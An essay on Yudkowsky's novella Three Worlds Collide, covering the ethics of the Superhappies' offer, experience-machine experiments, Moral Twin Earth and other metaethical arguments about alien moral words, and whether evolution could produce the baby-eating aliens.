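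Another objection is that the people who came out of the process wouldn't be the same people. One commenter said self-identity mattered "vastly more" than overall utility. But people survive large changes to their feelings, such as falling in love or recovering from depression, and few would rather die than recover. The humans in the story have also already come to accept nonconsensual sex, and another commenter doubted that losing romantic troubles was a much bigger change than that.

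Yudkowsky's essay "Value is Fragile", which he posted the day before the novella began, gives a better reason to worry about small changes. He argues that a future without a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He compares getting most of the values right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% like the person you wanted. He also imagines minds with nearly all human values but no boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

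But Yudkowsky writes that only some single losses would destroy all the value in the future, and the essay doesn't show that losing pain or embarrassment would be one of them. The Superhappies did without both and still wanted to explore.

One commenter used the essay to explain how the modification might go wrong. Removing pain could drive people insane, so the Superhappies would have to adjust human brains again. People without shame and guilt might behave badly, so the Superhappies would have to remove human aggression as well. Each repair would require another, until humans had become Superhappies with a few human habits. The commenter thought humans might keep more of themselves if they made the changes on their own, and wanted Yudkowsky to extend the Normal Ending to show what had gone wrong.

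This is probably the best argument for refusing, because it doesn't require anyone to think that pain is good, but it depends on how closely pain is tied to the rest of the mind. In 2019 doctors writing in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* described Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who had felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life, apparently because of a rare genetic mutation. She sometimes didn't notice she was burning herself until she smelled it, but she had worked as a teacher and raised a family. One case can't show that a whole species would be safe without pain, but it makes the chain of repairs seem less inevitable.

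Many people also think that art and achievement need suffering. Somebody who had never been unhappy in love might not get much out of *Anna Karenina*. But the Superhappies' terms list bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, not hard work or failure, so a person could presumably still spend ten years on a novel and throw it away. One reader expected art and science to advance with the Superhappies' technology. That may be optimistic about art, since much existing art is about the kinds of suffering the terms list.

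The novella's best example is the Engineer, who refuses to be spared his grief for Huygens. His reaction seems right, because if he felt cheerful about fifteen billion deaths, he would be missing something about what had happened. But this is a better argument for keeping the ability to grieve than for giving people something to grieve about. Nobody would have died at Huygens if the crew had accepted the Superhappies' offer.

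### Whose side are you on?

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could resist an alien takeover without first showing that the aliens were wrong. In his posthumous 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who want to run this part of the universe. They know human history well, and they conclude that things won't improve here until they remove us. Williams thinks the right question to ask a human who sided with the aliens on the merits would be, "Which side are you on?"

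Williams didn't think the universe has a point of view from which humans could matter more. Humans have only human ways of deciding what matters. He therefore denied that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism, and compared it to loyalty to a culture under threat.

Williams was also suspicious of unlimited sympathy. He thought that an observer who felt all the suffering on Earth at once would want to destroy the planet. The Superhappies are close to such an observer, and most of their crew collapses on reading the Babyeaters' archive. But they try to repair everyone instead of killing them, so perhaps Williams was too pessimistic about the effects of sympathy.

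Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher known for his work on animals, replied to the essay in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009). He pointed out that people ask whose side you are on in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to suggest that anyone who considers the merits is a traitor. He thought that if the aliens really are fair-minded, humans should consider the merits too.

Singer seems right that loyalty can't settle the matter alone. Otherwise the Babyeaters could use the same argument to keep outsiders away from their children, and the crew never accepts that. Yudkowsky can't rely on Williams either, since he sides with the human perspective because he thinks it is right, not because it is human. The Lord Pilot sounds much more like Williams when he asks his colleagues whether they are going to save the human species.

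### Experience machines in reverse

Philosophers already had a thought experiment about giving up a normal life for a happier one. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. They would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" supply the machines.

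Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in North Carolina, suspected that people refused to enter the experience machine mainly because they already had a life outside it. So he reversed the case. In his scenario, as the Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your brain has mistakenly been in an experience machine all along, and asks whether you want to be unplugged.

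De Brigard put this to 72 undergraduates, 24 for each of three versions. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to go back to reality, compared with 13% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In groups this small, the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

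*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) concludes that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. A later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), adds that people may also be avoiding risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13% figure from the prison scenario, which makes the effect look much larger than it was, because hardly anyone would want to wake up in prison.

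The other two versions suggest that familiarity and reality both matter. When the philosopher Dan Weijers gave people Nozick's original case, 84% preferred reality. In De Brigard's version with no information, about as many should have stayed in the machine if people cared only about keeping their present lives, or left it if they cared only about reality. Instead, the students split almost evenly.

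*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, part of FORRT's register of repeated experiments, lists one replication of De Brigard's study, by Florian Cova and colleagues in 2018, and records it as successful. But researchers disagree about what the result means. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) points out that De Brigard didn't remove status quo bias, because he made the machine the status quo.

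Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking people to choose between a machine and reality for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in each. Of 82 people, about 55% chose the machine for him, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) breaks down this difference of about 40 percentage points. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and removing the status quo for another 12, so status quo bias had a real effect but not the largest one.

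Boris was much happier in the machine than outside it. Rowland asked 81 people about a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. So most people seem to care somewhat about living in reality, and many would give it up for enough happiness.

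They may also care about who else is there. Leaving De Brigard's machine means losing everyone you know. When Weijers asked 140 people about a machine that would cut them off from their families and friends, 42% thought they should enter. In another group of 101, who were told that their families and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. The Normal Ending may be easier to accept because everyone changes together and nobody has to leave anyone behind.

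The Superhappies' offer is closer to a pill than to any of these machines, since humans who took the deal would still live in the real world with real friends. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that 29% of people would enter a machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world. In another experiment, 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities. If these answers are any guide, neither readers who would accept the Superhappies' offer nor those who would refuse it are unusual.

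The experiments don't show which ending is better. They were about what would be good for one person, and unlike refusing the Superhappies, staying out of the machine didn't require blowing up a star. Status quo bias doesn't clearly favour either ending, because humanity loses a planet in one and its pain in the other. The 12 points for choosing on a stranger's behalf may be more relevant, because readers of the novella are also choosing for strangers. Some who preferred the Normal Ending might have hesitated if the Superhappies had come for them.

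## Whether humans and aliens disagree or talk about different things

The readers who argued over the Superhappies' offer were all human, so they could assume they meant the same thing by "better". It is less clear that an alien would mean the same thing. If the Babyeaters' word for "good" means what the human word means, then humans and Babyeaters contradict each other and at least one side is wrong. If it means something else, both can speak truly and still go to war over the children. The fixed-reference and relativist readings both allow that neither side is mistaken, but a moral realist who thinks every species is trying to describe the same moral facts must say that at least one side is.

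The two stories suggest different answers. Readers of the parable seem to have nothing to disagree with the Pebblesorters about except arithmetic. Commenters on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* joked about the arithmetic. One said the correct heap was 42, someone objected "But 21!", and the next comment objected to 21 in the same way with "But 7!" Anyone can settle such a dispute by dividing, and nobody in the thread seems to have felt a duty to scatter a heap.

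The Babyeaters are different because when the Lady Sensory asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they were wrong, most readers probably understand what she is hoping for, even if they doubt it would work. Nobody seems to have polled readers on this, but some comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* treat the conflict as an ordinary moral disagreement. One commenter thought human and Babyeater morality differed only over how old a child has to be before society counts its life as valuable, which would make them different answers to the same question.

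Another commenter had hoped for something stranger, because humans already know about sacrificing individuals for the group. Someone replied that the Babyeaters don't value this. The good of the tribe explains how they came to care about eating children, but they don't reason from it now. This reading fits the story and makes the Babyeaters look more like the Pebblesorters, who can't explain why they care about heaps either.

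Changing the stories is one way to find out what makes the difference. Suppose the Pebblesorters turned their own children into pebbles. Humans would be horrified and would try to stop them, but it would be odd to tell a Pebblesorter that it had misjudged how much a child's life matters, because it has never tried to judge that. Suppose instead that the Babyeaters had long ago switched to eating crystal models of children, and thought any parent who refused was a coward and a traitor to the tribe. Nobody would get hurt, but a human could still argue with them, since humans also have opinions about cowardice and betrayal.

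The suffering explains why humans want to interfere, but it doesn't seem to fully explain why the Babyeaters seem *mistaken*. They also use their moral words for many of the same purposes as humans, such as praising loyalty and punishing cheats. As far as we know from the parable, the Pebblesorters use theirs only for heaps and whatever helps to make them.

Suppose the Lady Sensory had told a Babyeater, through the translation program, that it is wrong to eat a child who begs to live. Suppose the Babyeater had answered that it isn't wrong, and that a parent who spares the child does wrong. The program would have used "wrong" for both speakers, and philosophers disagree about whether that translation would be correct.

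### A missionary among cannibals

The English philosopher R. M. Hare discussed a similar case in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book, which tells him that their word for "good" happens to be "good". The cannibals understand that he uses the word to commend people. As Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, quote the passage, they are only surprised that he commends people who are "meek and gentle and do not collect large quantities of scalps". They commend people who are bold and burly and collect more scalps than average. (Plunkett and Sundell retell the case for its argument and reject its stereotype of native peoples.)

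Hare then considers what would follow if "good" got its meaning from the features of the people it is applied to. In the missionary's English it would mean, among other things, "doing no murder", and in the cannibals' language it would mean something like "productive of maximum scalps". The missionary could then call a man without scalps good, and the cannibals could call a great collector of scalps good, without disagreeing. Hare thinks they obviously would be disagreeing. He concludes that the word means the same on both sides, because both use it to commend. This is a form of *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral sentences mainly express attitudes, such as approval, instead of describing facts.

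On Hare's view, the translation program was right to use "wrong" twice. "To eat children" would be a bad translation of the Babyeater word for "good", because it describes what Babyeaters commend but omits that they are commending it. The Lady Sensory and the Babyeater disagree because she condemns what the Babyeater commends.

But the same reasoning applies to the Pebblesorters, who sincerely commend correct heaps. Hare could answer that humans hardly oppose them, because humans have nothing against heaps of 7. Similarly, a person who loves stamps has little to disagree about with someone who doesn't care about them. This explains part of the contrast between the stories. It is less helpful to someone who thinks the Babyeaters have made a mistake, because commending the wrong thing isn't the same as believing something false.

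### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a case like Hare's against a newer theory of moral words. They borrowed the setting from Hilary Putnam, who in 1975 imagined a planet called Twin Earth. It looks just like Earth, but the clear liquid in its lakes, which its inhabitants call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. Putnam thought that visitors from Earth, once they had analysed the liquid, would report that "water" means XYZ there. If a Twin Earth chemist says that water isn't H<sub>2</sub>O, she isn't contradicting chemists on Earth, because she is talking about something else.

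Some moral realists, including Richard Boyd, thought moral words might work in much the same way. People used the word "water" successfully for centuries before anyone knew what water was made of, and they might use "right" successfully without knowing what rightness is. On this theory, "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates how people use it. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of a society in which the property of maximising happiness regulates praise and blame, so that "right" there refers to maximising happiness.

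Horgan and Timmons's argument against this theory goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates the use of "right" is producing the most happiness.
2. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Its people also use "right" to judge actions and institutions and to decide what to do. But what regulates their use is a different property, whether a person could will that everyone act in the same way.
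3. If the theory is true, the two words refer to different properties, as "water" does on Putnam's two planets.
4. So if an Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't, they are not contradicting each other.
5. But the natural thing to say is that they are, and that "the differences involve belief and theory, not meaning".
6. So the theory is false.

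The argument was part of a larger attack on realism. J. L. Mackie had complained that it would be very strange for objective moral facts to depend on non-moral ones. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, revived the complaint by demanding an explanation of this dependence. They thought philosophers could explain how the mind depends on the body, and they wanted the same for morality. A theory like Boyd's would have explained it, because if "right" just refers to a natural property, rightness would naturally depend on nature.

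Yudkowsky's account of "right" differs from Boyd's because his standard includes the moral arguments that would change people's minds, but Horgan and Timmons's argument still works against it. Their argument works against any theory on which two communities refer to different things because they track different things. In 2009 they also used it against Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, on which moral words refer to whatever best fits a mature version of our ordinary moral beliefs. Jackson's view is quite close to the fixed-reference reading.

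The argument applies to Yudkowsky's view if, after hearing every moral argument, the twins would still refuse to kill the one and the Earthlings would still kill him. Yudkowsky's method would translate the twins' word "right" as "t-right". Killing the one is then right but not t-right, so both groups have spoken truly and have nothing to discuss. This is easy to accept about heaps of pebbles, but much harder when two people are standing over a potential victim and seem to be arguing about whether to kill him.

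*Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (Rubin 2014) discusses critics of Horgan and Timmons who still say that the two planets don't really disagree. Yudkowsky says the same about humans and the Pebblesorters, and would have to say it about the twins too.

Levy argues in *Moore on Twin Earth* that we can avoid the conclusion because, once we fill in the details of the case, the twins turn out either to agree with us or not to be making moral judgements at all. This would suit Yudkowsky, who says much the same about human disputes and the Pebblesorters.

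The Babyeaters don't fit so easily into either group. They disagree with humans about children, and more arguments wouldn't resolve this. But they have honour, painful duties and a system of punishment, so it is a stretch to say that they aren't moralising. Even Foot's requirement that moral beliefs have some connection with good and harm doesn't clearly exclude them, because the winnowing once kept their tribes from starving.

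### What students said about the pentagon-lovers

Horgan and Timmons's fifth step depends on what people find natural to say. Sarkissian and colleagues tested something close to that step with their Pentars, aliens much like the Pebblesorters. Pentars have no interest in friendship or love, and their main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The acts in the study were more like something from the novella. In one, a man called Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by.

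The researchers asked students to imagine that a classmate thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. The other person was either Sam (an ordinary student at the same college), a member of an isolated Amazonian warrior tribe called the Mamilons, or a Pentar. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong.

| Who thinks the act is permissible | Average when each student read about one judge (223 students, New York) | Average when each student read about all three (61 students, South Carolina) |
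|---|---|---|
| Sam | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average students thought that either Sam or the classmate had to be wrong, but leaned towards saying that the classmate and the Pentar could both be right about killing a child for his looks. People often correct themselves when they see that they are treating similar cases differently, but the students in the second column saw all three cases and didn't. The standard deviations were around 2 points, though, so many students' answers were far from the average.

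Four more studies help explain the result. In Singapore, 151 students showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Among 118 students in South Carolina, the killer's nationality (American or Algerian) made no overall difference, so people were responding to who was judging the act rather than who had done it.

Politeness about foreign opinions doesn't explain the answers either. At Duke University, 88 students read about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. The average rating was 3.3 when the two disagreed about acts like robbing the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, and 5.5 when they disagreed about whether pasta grows on trees or whether Napoleon rode into battle in a helicopter.

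In the last study, 90 students rated separately whether one of the two beliefs had to be incorrect and whether one side must lack a good reason for its belief. In the moral cases, they tended to reject the first claim (2.9) but leaned towards accepting the second (4.4). In the cases about pasta and Napoleon, the pattern was reversed (4.7 and 3.0). So the students weren't simply excusing the Mamilon for being badly informed.

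These results suggest that people don't conclude an alien must be wrong about an act just because the act is horrible. Perhaps the Babyeaters seem mistaken partly because they love their children and care about honour, which the Pentars wouldn't. If so, a Babyeater in the same experiment might score closer to the Mamilon than to the Pentar, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The experiment's results can't distinguish between the relativist and fixed-reference readings. Sarkissian and colleagues compare moral claims with the claim that January is a winter month, which is true in one hemisphere and false in the other. This is the relativist reading, in which both judges use the same word and the truth of their claims depends on a standard. But a student who thought the Pentar's word meant something else altogether would also have said that neither judge had to be wrong. The questionnaire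 gave both opinions in English, using "morally wrong" for the classmate's and "morally permissible" for the Pentar's, so the answers couldn't show whether a student thought the words differed in meaning.

In the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), one of the researchers attributes the pattern to how far people open their minds to other perspectives. Moss et al. (2025) give a more complicated account in *Signaling intolerance*. They describe people as pluralists who treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and they list social distance as only one of several influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) also says that people's intuitions about relativism vary widely.

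Other researchers doubt that questions like these measure belief in objective truth at all. In 2020, Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright, who had worked on the Pentar studies, designed a survey to address some of these doubts. Most of their participants denied that there were objective truths about most moral issues, so people may be relativists even without considering aliens.

In the most relevant follow-up, *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018), Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked people separately whether two speakers disagreed and whether at least one of them had to be incorrect. In some cases, people said that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. Hare, Horgan and Timmons all assumed that two people who really disagree about what is good or right must be making incompatible claims with the same word, but ordinary speakers don't always seem to think so.

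### Whether the feeling of disagreement is evidence

In *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2014 draft, published in 2016), Dowell grants that people feel the inhabitants of Earth and Moral Twin Earth disagree, but thinks this is no evidence about what moral words mean.

She starts from a difference between the two Twin Earths. Putnam asks English speakers whether their own word "water" applies to an unfamiliar liquid. Horgan and Timmons ask them whether an English word means the same as a word in a language that nobody speaks, which is a question for a translator. A person can use the word "elm" correctly without knowing what would make a word in an imaginary language mean "elm" too.

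Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn to speak. The average child knows about sixty thousand words by the end of high school, and has learned many of them from a single encounter. A blind child may learn to recognise water by taste and feel, and a child who lives by the sea may learn to recognise it by sight. Both can ask for water and get it, though neither has a way of recognising water that would work everywhere. Children also learn moral words when they are very young. If knowing the word "right" required being able to interpret the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth, no small child would know it.

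What a word refers to may instead depend on facts that its users have never thought about. Dowell borrows one such theory from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who illustrates it with beavers. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the others take cover. Beavers are skittish, so most slaps are false alarms. But a slap still means danger, because taking cover helps the other beavers only when there is danger. On this theory, a word similarly refers to whatever it has to correspond to to do the job that keeps people using it.

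On this view, the Lady Sensory could be certain that the Babyeater is contradicting her and still be wrong. To find out, she would need to learn what has kept the human word "right" and its Babyeater counterpart in use. The Babyeater word survived because it helped tribes to eat most of their young and punish parents who cheated. No human word for "right" has a history like that, so the two words could easily refer to different things, as Yudkowsky thinks they do. But both words have also helped to hold groups together, and if that function determines what they refer to, they may be closer in meaning than they seem.

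Dowell also notices a flaw in how philosophers usually describe these cases. They say the twins use the word "right". Linguists generally count two words as the same only if they have the same meaning, so this description assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. She rewrites the case with a word "R" that works in the twins' lives much as "right" works in ours. The novella relies on the same assumption whenever its translation program translates a Babyeater word as "wrong".

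Horgan and Timmons defend their intuitions in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, but against a different critic, Jorn Sonderholm, who tried to debunk them in 2013. Somebody could also answer Dowell that real interpreters have to start from some evidence. If people use a word to settle arguments, justify punishments and decide what to do, an interpreter has some reason to translate it as "right", and the intuition about the twins may be a quick summary of that kind of evidence. Even so, a quick summary is a weak basis for rejecting a whole theory of meaning.

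If Dowell is right, Yudkowsky's case is weakened too. The parable works because readers see at once that the Pebblesorters are talking about something other than morality. But that impression, like the sense of disagreeing with the Babyeaters, is a judgement about the meaning of a word in an imaginary language. If such judgements are no evidence against the fixed-reference reading, they are no evidence for it either.

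### Arguing over which word to use

Plunkett and Sundell accept that the missionary and the cannibals disagree, but deny that this shows the two sides mean the same thing by "good". People can also disagree about how to use a word, often without mentioning language. In 2006, astronomers who agreed about Pluto's size and orbit still argued about whether it was a planet. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation*. It can be worth having, because how people treat something often depends on what they call it. For example, a government has more to answer for if it admits to torture than if it admits only to harsh questioning.

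The Lady Sensory and the Babyeater might both be saying something true, because she uses "wrong" for one standard and the Babyeater uses its word for another. But they still disagree about which standard should decide what happens to the child. This also explains why the Pebblesorters seem different. Humans and Pebblesorters don't need to agree on a standard for heaps unless they both want the pebbles.

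Plunkett and Sundell don't claim to have shown that every moral dispute is like this. They argue, and repeat in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, that it takes a good deal of further argument to get from a genuine disagreement to the conclusion that both sides mean the same thing by their words. This helps relativists as much as Yudkowsky. Philosophers have often objected that if "morally right" means something like "approved by my community", people from different communities can't disagree about what is morally right, but they can if Plunkett and Sundell are correct.

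In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. To see why someone might think so, suppose the Babyeaters want good relations with humans and agree to call child-eating "wrong" whenever they speak to them. The humans would have won the argument about the word, but the Babyeaters would still eat the children, and the Lady Sensory would not think she had got what she wanted.

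Plunkett and Sundell could reply that these Babyeaters have only changed a label. The negotiation is about which concept to use in deciding how to live, and the Babyeaters haven't given theirs up. That seems fair, but it makes the dispute harder to describe. The two sides now disagree about which concept they *should* live by, and "should" is one of the words whose meaning was in doubt. By each side's standard, both sides should live by that side's concept.

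### Two guides to action

The philosopher Matti Eklund discusses a similar problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He considers communities that have a word with the same role in guiding action as our "ought" but which refers to something else. If we write the Babyeaters' word as "ought\*", it is true both that they ought\* to eat their children and that they ought not to, and no discovery about the world will show that either side has made an error.

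Many realists would find this disappointing, because they want reality itself to favour some ways of living over others, a view Eklund calls *ardent realism*. But it is hard to see how reality could favour the human way if the Babyeaters describe reality just as accurately. Asking which of the two words people ought to use doesn't help, because that question already contains one of them. A Babyeater would ask which word people ought\* to use and get a different answer. Both sides seem to be trying to ask some further question, but neither has a neutral word for it.

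Eklund explores a possible solution for the realist, which is that a word's role in guiding action determines what it refers to. Any two words with the same role would then refer to the same thing, so no community could use a word with that role to refer to something else. Contrary to the fixed-reference reading, the Lady Sensory and the Babyeater would be talking about the same thing, and at least one of them would be wrong. But it is hard to explain why the role should determine reference, since how creatures use a word in making decisions doesn't obviously show which decisions are correct.

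The proposal also seems to apply to the Pebblesorters. They eat, mate and work for the sake of correct heaps, so their word "correct" guides action as thoroughly as any word could. If guiding action is enough, humans disagree with them about how to live, as they do with the Babyeaters, and readers who see no disagreement are mistaken.

A narrower role for moral words would fit readers' reactions better. Creatures use moral words to guide action and also to decide how to treat one another, for example whom to trust and when to punish. The Babyeaters' word does all of this and the Pebblesorters' word mostly doesn't, which is a reason to call only the Babyeaters' word moral. Their word might still refer to something different from ours, since two moral words might track different standards.

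*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a recent book by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, describes an imaginary visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is right and everything about what is right in the twins' sense. The visitor still has to choose which kind of knowledge to consult. The ship's Xenopsychologist could end up in this position after enough years studying the Babyeater archive. She would know that eating a child is wrong and that a Babyeater ought\* to do it, and learning more about either wouldn't tell her which to act on.

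Yudkowsky would probably say she has nothing to decide, because the child will die if she doesn't act. But a Babyeater would find the decision just as easy, so this answer doesn't solve the ardent realist's problem.

*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* also points out that the kind of knowledge the twins have would be practically as bad as false beliefs about what is right, because people who acted on it would still do the wrong thing. For the child, it makes no difference whether the Babyeater is mistaken about morality or correct about something else. It might affect what the Lady Sensory should try, though. If the Babyeater is mistaken, an argument might show it the mistake, even if nobody on the ship has thought of one. If it is correct about something else, there is no mistake for her to point out, but she can still bargain with it, threaten it or try to change what it cares about.

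## Whether evolution could produce Babyeaters

Philosophers can argue about what a Babyeater means by "good" without asking whether a Babyeater could exist. But value contingency, the claim that a species' deepest values could have been different, depends on such creatures being possible. Anyone who worries about meeting them must also think they are reasonably likely. If Babyeaters could evolve but almost never would, someone could accept value contingency and still expect most aliens to have tolerable morals.

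Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued only that a very different morality was possible. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it was about as intelligent as a human, though not necessarily a human conscience. Animals might differ as much about right and wrong as they do about what they admire. His extreme example was people who grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

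The Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe was appalled, and complained that Darwin had reduced conscience to the "provincial prejudice" of one little world, which better-informed people on Mars would smile at (quoted in Lillehammer, *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*). The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who was calmer, felt sure that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied that humans had often controlled theirs by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the bee's method would be any milder.

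Darwin also told Cobbe that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community. Lillehammer points out that if serving the community is enough to justify what the bees do, Darwin has to approve of female infanticide too, unless he can show that it didn't serve the communities that practised it.

Like Darwin's imagined bees, the Babyeaters kill close relatives for the sake of the group and call it holy. Real bees do kill their brothers, so evolution can produce the habit in bees, and the only question is whether it would survive intelligence. The Babyeaters are much harder to explain because a tribe combines many parents who need not be related, while the bees in a hive are one family.

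### How the novella explains them

The Xenopsychologist's explanation relies on *group selection*, natural selection through differences between groups. A trait that helps groups last longer or start more new groups can spread even though it harms the individuals who have it. The difficulty is that selfish members get the benefit without the harm, so they leave more offspring than their neighbours.

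Yudkowsky had discussed this in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay from 2007. Some biologists in the middle of the twentieth century believed that predators limited their own breeding so as not to run out of prey. Yudkowsky thinks this was possible but very difficult. It requires

C / B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is what restraint costs the animal, B is what its neighbours gain, and F<sub>ST</sub> is how closely related the neighbours are on average. Suppose a fox gives up one cub and this saves four of its neighbours' cubs. C/B is then 1/4, so the neighbours have to be more closely related than half-siblings.

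The essay also describes a simulation in which altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3%, groups of altruists do twice as well as selfish groups, and each group has 25 members. Altruists and selfish animals both survive. When the groups have 50 members, or altruism lowers fitness by 6%, the altruists die out.

A Babyeater tribe of unrelated parents would easily fail this test, so the novella adds punishment, which removes the advantage of sparing one's own young. Punishing cheats is dangerous, and everyone would prefer to leave it to somebody else, so the Babyeaters also punish those who fail to punish.

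The later step from these emotions to honour and friendship is fairly believable, because evolution often puts existing traits to new uses. It is harder to explain how the system could have started.

### Carl Shulman's objections

The longest argument about the biology is between Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman, who commented as "Carl" on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. Shulman asked why each family didn't have its own pen, with the tribe dividing its food among the parents and the parents feeding their own children. He argued that the Babyeaters can evidently recognise their own young, because otherwise parents couldn't favour them. He added that feeding one's own offspring is extremely common in nature and much simpler than tribal policing.

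Shulman also thought the common pen would reward laziness. Suppose a tribe has ten adults, each with ten days of work to divide between spawning and farming. A day of spawning produces ten infants, and two days of farming produce enough food to raise one child. Everyone puts their infants and crystal in the common pen, and the adults fairly eat however many children the food can't support.

| What the adults do | Infants in the pen | Children the food can raise |
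|---|---|---|
| Everyone farms for 8 days | 200 | 40 |
| One adult stops farming and only spawns | 280 | 36 |
| Everyone stops farming | 1,000 | 0 |
| The tribe makes everyone farm for 9½ days | 50 | 47 |

In the first row, each adult has four surviving children. In the second, the lazy adult has 100 of the 280 infants, which leaves it with about 13 survivors, while everyone else has between two and three. The lazy adult hasn't broken the main rule of Babyeater morality, since it lets the tribe eat its children like anybody else's. But its descendants will inherit its habits, and the tribe will move towards the situation in the third row.

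A tribe could prevent this by punishing adults who don't farm. But then it would do better with the arrangement in the last row of the table, where it raises 47 children instead of 40 and eats only three instead of 160. Shulman imagined a gene that made its carriers enforce this kind of rule. Tribes with the gene would grow faster and win more wars, and there would be much less baby-eating. With separate pens there would be nothing to enforce, because if a parent spawned 100 infants and grew no crystal, the infants would starve.

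Yudkowsky answered that infants might take much less effort to produce than this. The Babyeaters' brains are small, and a child needs most of its resources later, when it starts to grow quickly. Suppose a day of spawning produces 100 infants instead of ten. Each adult can then have 20 infants in a fifth of a day and spend the rest of its time farming, and the tribe will raise 49 children and eat 151. If every adult had only five infants, the time saved would let the whole tribe raise less than one extra child, so selection against the waste would be weak.

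This is a good reply, but if infants take few resources to produce, laziness becomes more tempting, since a day off from farming now adds 100 infants to the pen. The tribe would still have to police farming. Shulman also doubted that the infants could take so few resources, because they are big enough to see in the aliens' pictures. He asked why the adults didn't become dwarfs if a tiny body can support a full-sized brain, since five hundred dwarfs with tools would probably beat one giant.

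Yudkowsky also argued that evolution often misses improvements that look simple. A lone Babyeater with Shulman's gene would consider its neighbours evil, and they would cast it out. Shulman replied that one or two determined punishers could make a whole group comply by threatening the rest, and that the baby-eating rule must have started in much the same way. Shulman seems right. Yudkowsky can explain why baby-eating might persist once every tribe enforces it, and Shulman agreed that parents who fed only their own young couldn't spread in such a world. It is much harder to explain why the tribes would adopt the baby-eating rule before simpler ones.

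### Ants, and what Yudkowsky conceded

Another commenter brought up ants, which cooperate although they aren't clones. Male ants develop from unfertilised eggs, so full sisters inherit the same genes from their father and share three quarters of their genes on average. An ant would share only half with a daughter. Shulman said that because of this, what is best for the colony is usually also best for the sisters, so they don't need elaborate punishments.

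Worker ants can lay unfertilised eggs that become sons, but in many species other workers stop them, often by eating the eggs. Yudkowsky also found a paper on policing in a group of clones. He thought that if ants could police each other, it wasn't crazy to suppose that creatures as clever as chimpanzees could too, by punishing those who don't punish.

The comparison shows that policing can evolve, but it probably supports Shulman's argument more. Strassmann and Queller (2007) explain in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms* that the members of most animal groups work at cross-purposes, and that social insects are the most obvious exception. Kinship already reduces conflict among ants, so policing only has to deal with what remains, whereas the Babyeaters would have to rely on policing for nearly all their cooperation.

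Yudkowsky admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens for his story, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and then came up with an explanation. He accuses the old biologists of the same thing in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, though he was writing fiction and knew he was doing it. He still maintained that nothing he knew about evolution ruled the Babyeaters out. He said they would need good memories for who had done what, punishment of those who didn't punish, and frequent wars of extermination. Babyeaters don't have two sexes, so there would be no women for the winners of a war to spare, and a defeated tribe would disappear completely.

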